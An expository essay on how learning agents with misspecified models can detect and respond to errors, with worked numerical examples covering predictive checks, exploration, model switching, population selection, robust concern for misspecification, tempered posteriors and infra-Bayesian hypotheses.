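An agent can compare the outcomes of each action with what its belief predicts for that action, which statisticians call a predictive check. The overconfident agent that settled on an effort of 2.30 would pass every check, because its predictions are wrong only at other levels of effort.

The monopolist that switches between prices of 2 and 10 would fail a check of its predictions against observed sales. Its equilibrium belief predicts average sales of 33.3 and 6.7 at these prices, but the true averages are 34 and 2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so sales in a single round at the high price are typically 4.7 standard deviations below the prediction.

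But the monopolist would not discover that its model is wrong if it compared only its total revenue with its forecast. It expects revenue of 66.7 at either price, and it earns 66.7 on average. The two match because, at the best-fitting slope, the errors in predicted sales average zero when each is multiplied by the price, and an error in sales times the price is an error in revenue.

Bayes' rule makes neither comparison, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

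### Exploring on a schedule

Passing a check gives an agent no evidence about actions it hasn't tried. It can get that evidence by forcing itself to explore, for example by choosing an option at random with probability 1/t in round t. As in the earlier bandit example, it then tries every option infinitely often, and if payoffs are bounded, the total expected loss from exploring grows only like log t.

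This schedule can be far too slow. Suppose the overconfident agent occasionally returned to an effort of 3, where it expects an output of 11.51 but would get 12 on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 38 trials at that effort before the average is three standard errors from its prediction. Exploring with probability 1/t, it would need more than 10 quadrillion rounds to collect those trials. Exploring in 1% of rounds would take about 3,800 rounds, but the loss from trying bad options would grow in proportion to time.

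The agent would also have to check the trials separately to notice the error. Bayes' rule combines them with the rest of the data, and under the 1/t schedule their share of the data goes to zero, so the agent's estimate of the return would stay at 2.30. Even an effort of 3 in every round would only raise the estimate to 2.4, while the true value is 3. Exploration changes which of the model's hypotheses fits best, but it can't add a better one.

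*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering, for controllers that assume linear dynamics, normal noise and quadratic costs. If the true dynamics are outside the model, the estimate converges to the best fit under the exploration policy that produced the data. The controller performs badly if the remaining error is in a direction that strongly affects the control cost, as it may be. The randomness in Thompson sampling does not fix this either, as Dai and colleagues showed with the agent that keeps choosing an inferior option. They also cite Lin Fan and Peter Glynn's finding that bandit algorithms optimized for a particular model are fragile even when that model is only slightly wrong.

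### Switching to a rival model

An agent that has noticed an error in its model needs another model to switch to. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that has two models and acts on one at a time. After each round, the agent calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all its data under the rival model divided by their probability under the initial model. Each probability is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by the model's prior. The agent switches to the rival if the factor exceeds a threshold α, such as 20, and switches back if it falls below 1/α. A full Bayesian would put a prior over both models and average their predictions, but Ba argues that people can't attach sensible probabilities to entire worldviews.

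Under this rule, the agent judges its model only against rival models. Ba contrasts it with a rule studied by In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa, under which the agent tests its current model directly against the data. The monopolist's model would soon fail such a test, but under Ba's rule the monopolist would keep it until it had a rival model that fit better.

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2, which costs a(a + 0.5). Average sales are (a + b)ω, where the artist's talent b is 1 and demand ω is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist doesn't know the demand and starts with a model that assumes the wrong value for talent, whereas the rival model uses the correct value.

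An artist who believes b is 2 can settle on zero effort. Sales then average 2, which implies a demand of 1, and at that demand zero effort is best. The rival model can't predict these sales any better, so the artist can keep using the wrong model.

An artist who believes b is 0 has no such resting point. An effort of 1 produces sales of 4, which implies a demand of 4, but at that demand an effort of 2 is best. An effort of 2 produces sales of 6, which implies a demand of 3, but at that demand an effort of 1 is best. No single demand fits both results, so the Bayes factor in favour of the correct model grows without limit and the artist eventually switches to it, whatever the threshold. With a noise variance of 1 and the best compromise demand of 3.5, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows by about 0.2 per round, so the Bayes factor passes a threshold of a million in about 70 rounds. Ba concludes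 that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence.

Ba's general theorem identifies the models that can persist against every rival, including the true model, under at least one prior. They are the models with a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model has a positive probability of reaching and never leaving. Allowing only rivals close to the current model doesn't weaken this requirement, because if a model mispredicts the outcomes the agent keeps seeing, moving all its predictions slightly towards the truth gives a nearby rival that fits better.

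Whether the wrong model persists also depends on its prior. Let π be the prior probability that the overconfident artist assigns to a demand of 1. While the artist makes no effort, a demand of 1 gives the data the same probability as the true model does, so the artist's model gives the data at least π times the true model's probability. The true model's Bayes factor therefore never exceeds 1/π, and it approaches 1/π as the posterior concentrates on a demand of 1. If the threshold for switching models is a Bayes factor of 20, the artist keeps the wrong model when π is above 5% and eventually drops it when π is lower.

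The same arithmetic can make an agent abandon a correct model. Suppose a correct model spreads its prior evenly over 100 hypotheses, and only the true one is right about the action the agent is taking. A wrong model with a single hypothesis that is also right about this action will reach a Bayes factor close to 100, and an agent with a threshold of 20 will switch to it. A lower threshold therefore makes it easier to leave any model, whether wrong or correct. Jin shows that if two models fit equally well and each has a continuum of hypotheses, the agent settles on the one with the smaller learning coefficient.

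The number of rivals also matters. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), an earlier draft by Ba, shows that an agent with unlimited rivals may abandon even the true model, because some rival will fit the noise by chance. Capping the number of rivals and setting a high enough switching threshold α makes this unlikely. When the current model contains only the truth, each rival's Bayes factor is a martingale that starts at 1, so it has at most a 1/α chance of ever reaching α. With five rivals and a threshold of 100, the agent has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the truth.

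### Which errors survive in a population

People also give up models because others do better with different ones. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a large population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's results, and models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. They ask what happens when a few people adopt a slightly larger model.

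A larger model fits the data at least as well, but it can lead to worse choices. In one version of the monopolist's problem, sellers consider intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 10/3. The belief that the intercept is 40 and the slope is 10/3 supports a range of equilibria, in which between 7/8 and 35/36 of sellers charge 2 and the rest charge 10.

- If 35/36 of sellers charge 2, the main feature that the model can't explain is the high sales at that price. Sellers with a slightly larger model raise their estimate of the intercept, which makes the high price look better. They earn 20, compared with an average of 66.7, and their model dies out.
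- If 90% of sellers charge 2, the main unexplained feature is the low sales at a price of 10. Sellers with the larger model raise their estimate of the slope and charge 2. They earn 68, compared with an average of 63.2, and their model spreads.

The result depends on the model's exact parameter limits. If the slope could go up to 3.5, as in the earlier version, sellers who raised the intercept slightly would also raise the slope by a third as much. This would make the low price look better, so the larger model would spread in the first case too.

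Relaxing an assumption can also make people overcorrect. In another example, workers choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 under a tax whose rate jumps at an income of 16/3, and their average payoffs are about 2.50, 2.80 and 2.60 respectively. Workers who believe the tax is proportional to income mistake their average tax rate for the rate on additional income, and choose 5. A worker who allows for a curved tax schedule sees incomes close to the jump, concludes that the rate rises steeply everywhere, and chooses 3. This worker understands the tax system more accurately but gets a lower payoff than the others, so the original error persists.

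A new model can still help people who don't adopt it. If the few who do adopt it take an unusual action, everyone can learn from the results, and the others may find a better action even if the adopters earn less. But Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that a self-confirming equilibrium persists under every enlargement of the model, because no hypothesis can better fit the data it produces. Forced experimentation could break the equilibrium, though they expect this to take much longer than changes prompted by data that a model can't explain.

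In games, higher payoffs are not a reliable sign that a model is closer to the truth, because an agent with a wrong model may earn more than one with a correct model. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm's wrong beliefs lead it to produce 6 and its rival knows this, the rival produces 3 and the mistaken firm earns 18. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, show that such advantages can depend on how common a model is. People with one model may do worse than others against every type of opponent while their model is rare, but do better on average once it is common, because playing each other gives them data that lead to more useful beliefs.

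### Acting more cautiously when the model fits badly

An agent with no better model can still trust its current one less. In Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent updates by Bayes' rule but values an action by

V(a) = Σθ μ(θ) minₚ [Eₚ u(a, y) + KL(p ‖ Qθ(· | a)) / λ]

For each hypothesis θ, the agent imagines an adversary that replaces the predicted outcome distribution with a worse one, p. The adversary incurs a penalty for moving away from the prediction, which is smaller when the agent's concern λ is larger. When λ is close to zero, V is close to the ordinary expected payoff.

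The concern comes from a running check of the model. After t rounds,

λₜ = Lₜ / (ct)

where Lₜ is the log-likelihood advantage of the best-fitting distribution in a much broader class over the best hypothesis in the model, and c is a constant. If one hypothesis fits best, λₜ approaches its average KL divergence from the truth, divided by c.

In Lanzani's simplest example, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only 90% and 40% possible. Because 40% fits the data better, an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. For the concerned agent, λ approaches 0.081/c. Once it believes the rate is 40%, it prefers staying out to betting on tails when λ exceeds 0.405, so it stays out if c is below 0.2. It avoids the loss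 but misses the average of 0.2 per round it could earn by betting on heads.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this way of setting λ gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff is almost as high as what its safest action guarantees, and if its model is nearly correct, it does almost as well as an agent that knows the truth. A suitable c exists for each problem in which one hypothesis fits best whatever the agent does and learning about one action also settles beliefs about the others. These conditions exclude bandit problems, and the right c varies from one problem to another.

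The guarantees can fail if the agent's concern that its model is wrong responds much more weakly or strongly to the evidence. If a misspecified agent is too lenient and settles on an action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, just as it would be if the agent had no such concern. If the agent is too demanding, it settles on the action whose worst case is best. If the model perfectly predicts the outcomes of the agent's chosen action, the concern disappears, so this repair would not help the overconfident agent.

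When agents worry that their model may be wrong, their caution can reduce some biases and increase others. Workers who think a progressive tax is proportional work too much, and this worry makes them work less. Buyers who don't realize that sellers ask more for better goods tend to bid too little, and they may bid even less if they are worried, because a risky purchase becomes less attractive.

### Cycles of trust and distrust

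The concern can also keep an agent's behaviour from settling. If the monopolist always charged 2, its model would fit perfectly, so its concern would disappear and charging 10 would look better. Charging 10 would then produce sales that don't fit the model, and the concern would return. Because revenue varies more at the high price, a concern of λ lowers the value of charging 10 by 50λ and of charging 2 by 2λ. With c = 1, the monopolist still switches between prices, but the equilibrium share of rounds at the high price falls from one in 36 to about one in 83, and average revenue rises from 66.7 to 67.4.

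Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. A central bank's model does not account for aggressive policy making inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the model fits well, so the bank trusts it and becomes aggressive. The model then fits badly, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani shows that if the frequencies of the two policies converge, the limit is an equilibrium in which the bank's belief and concern both match the data those frequencies produce.

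Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, try to remove these cycles by making the agent prefer simple worst cases. They add μ times the entropy of p to the expression the adversary minimizes, which also penalizes the adversary for spreading out its distribution. A risky option has a simple worst case, concentrated on the bad outcome. A safe option has the same payoff whatever happens, so the adversary can't lower that payoff by concentrating on one outcome. The safe option's entropy term is therefore larger, which raises its value relative to the risky option.

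For example, suppose a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, the safe option's two outcomes are equally likely, and λ is 1. If the safe option pays 0.55, the agent prefers the risky option without the penalty and the safe option once μ exceeds about 0.93. Fudenberg and Mudekereza use a safe payoff of 0.4 and state that a strong enough penalty also reverses the preference in that case, but their formula gives the risky option a higher value for every μ.

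When the agent chooses repeatedly, the penalty is set in proportion to the concern. The theorem for this case shows that with one safe and one risky action, a strong enough penalty ends the cycles and the agent settles on the safe action. It assumes that the concern stays within fixed limits in any equilibrium that uses the risky action. It also assumes that whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, the safe action's worst case has higher entropy by some minimum amount. Without this entropy gap, the cycles can continue. The penalty must also stay below a limit set by the largest possible concern, and the theorem doesn't show that a strong enough penalty always exists below that limit.

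The penalty couldn't keep the monopolist at the low price. At that price the model fits perfectly, so the concern and the penalty both go to zero, and the monopolist again prefers to charge 10.

### Updating more slowly

Another approach changes Bayes' rule itself. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

μₜ(θ) ∝ μ₀(θ) Πₖ Qθ(yₖ | aₖ)^η

With η = 0.5, the agent needs twice as many observations to reach the same confidence.

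Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, show why this can help. They simulated data in which about half of the points had no noise, while the learner assumed the same noise everywhere. The true curve was simple and belonged to the model, but ordinary Bayesian regression gave too much weight to complicated curves and predicted badly. This can happen because an average of several bad hypotheses may predict better than the best single one, so the data keep supporting the mixture. A small enough η removes this advantage. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by computing the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and testing how well hypotheses drawn from it would have predicted the next one.

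The condition for a suitable η is closely related to the one Frick and colleagues use to prove that beliefs converge. When η = 1/3, the tempered agent's actual odds behave like the cube root of the odds in their argument.

Tempering helps an acting agent less when it has only a few hypotheses. It multiplies every change in the log-odds by η, so the best-fitting hypotheses and the Berk–Nash equilibria stay the same. The Thompson sampling agent whose two hypotheses undermine each other would still choose option A in 36% of rounds. When each hypothesis supports itself, a small η reduces the role of chance, so which hypothesis the agent settles on depends largely on its prior.

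The agent also loses coherence. Suppose its prior is 0.2 that option B succeeds with probability 0.8 rather than 0.3. With η = 0.5, a success raises its belief in the higher success rate to 0.29 and a failure lowers it to 0.12. The agent expects a success with probability 0.4, so its expected posterior is 0.187, below its present belief of 0.2.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

An agent can also avoid claiming to know exact probabilities. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of posts beginning in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. It might specify how every second flip of a coin behaves and allow any behavior on the others. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff over the set. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the world is too complicated for the agent to describe in full.

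Updating such a set is harder than updating a single distribution. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise wins if it correctly guesses red or black. Planning to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mixture, while planning to guess red might win with probability only 1/3, so the agent should plan to guess black. But if it learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately, black may have probability zero while red has at least 1/3, so the agent would abandon its plan and guess red.

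Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this reversal. For each distribution in the set, the agent tracks how probable the observation was and what it would have won if it had observed something else. If the mixture has few black balls, guessing black is unlikely to succeed now, but the agent had a better chance of winning with a yellow ball. When the agent counts both, guessing black is still worth 2/3 for every mixture.

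In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies agents choosing among options that each have an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. For certain problems of this kind, the paper bounds how far the agent's reward can fall below the best worst-case reward under the true sets. That benchmark may be much lower than the reward the agent could get if it knew the actual distributions. The bound also requires the true sets to be among those the agent considers, so the agent's model can still be misspecified.

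Worst-case choice can also discourage exploration. If one set contains both possible success rates for option B, 0.8 and 0.3, the worst case is always 0.3, so the agent will never try B instead of A, however patient it is. Ba cites a related finding by Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues that aversion to unknown probabilities makes an agent more likely to get stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium. A prior over several smaller sets can give the agent a reason to explore again.

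### Designing experiments that can expose an error

An agent that chooses experiments can reserve some of them for testing its model. The learner that fitted a straight line to y = x² took all its measurements at x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose it instead takes ten of 100 measurements at x = 0. Its fitted line drops from about y = 1 to y = 0.9, which still describes the curve poorly. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a predictive check would now reveal the error, because the ten measurements at x = 0 average about 0, nearly six standard errors below the line.

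If the straight line is correct, this test increases the slope's standard error by only about 5%, because it replaces a tenth of the measurements at the ends, which are the only ones that provide information about the slope. The learner still calculates a lower expected information gain for the middle measurements than for the ones they replace, so it will take them only if it assigns some value to testing the model itself.

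Abdulsamad and colleagues instead choose experiments cautiously, by planning for an adversary that can change the outcome distribution within limits. As with Lanzani's constant c, someone has to decide how large an error to guard against. Reserved measurements don't require such a limit, but they can reveal only errors at the points the learner tests. If the true curve were y = x³ − x, a learner that tested only x = −1, 0 and 1 would conclude that y = 0 fits perfectly, because the curve's height is zero at all three points.
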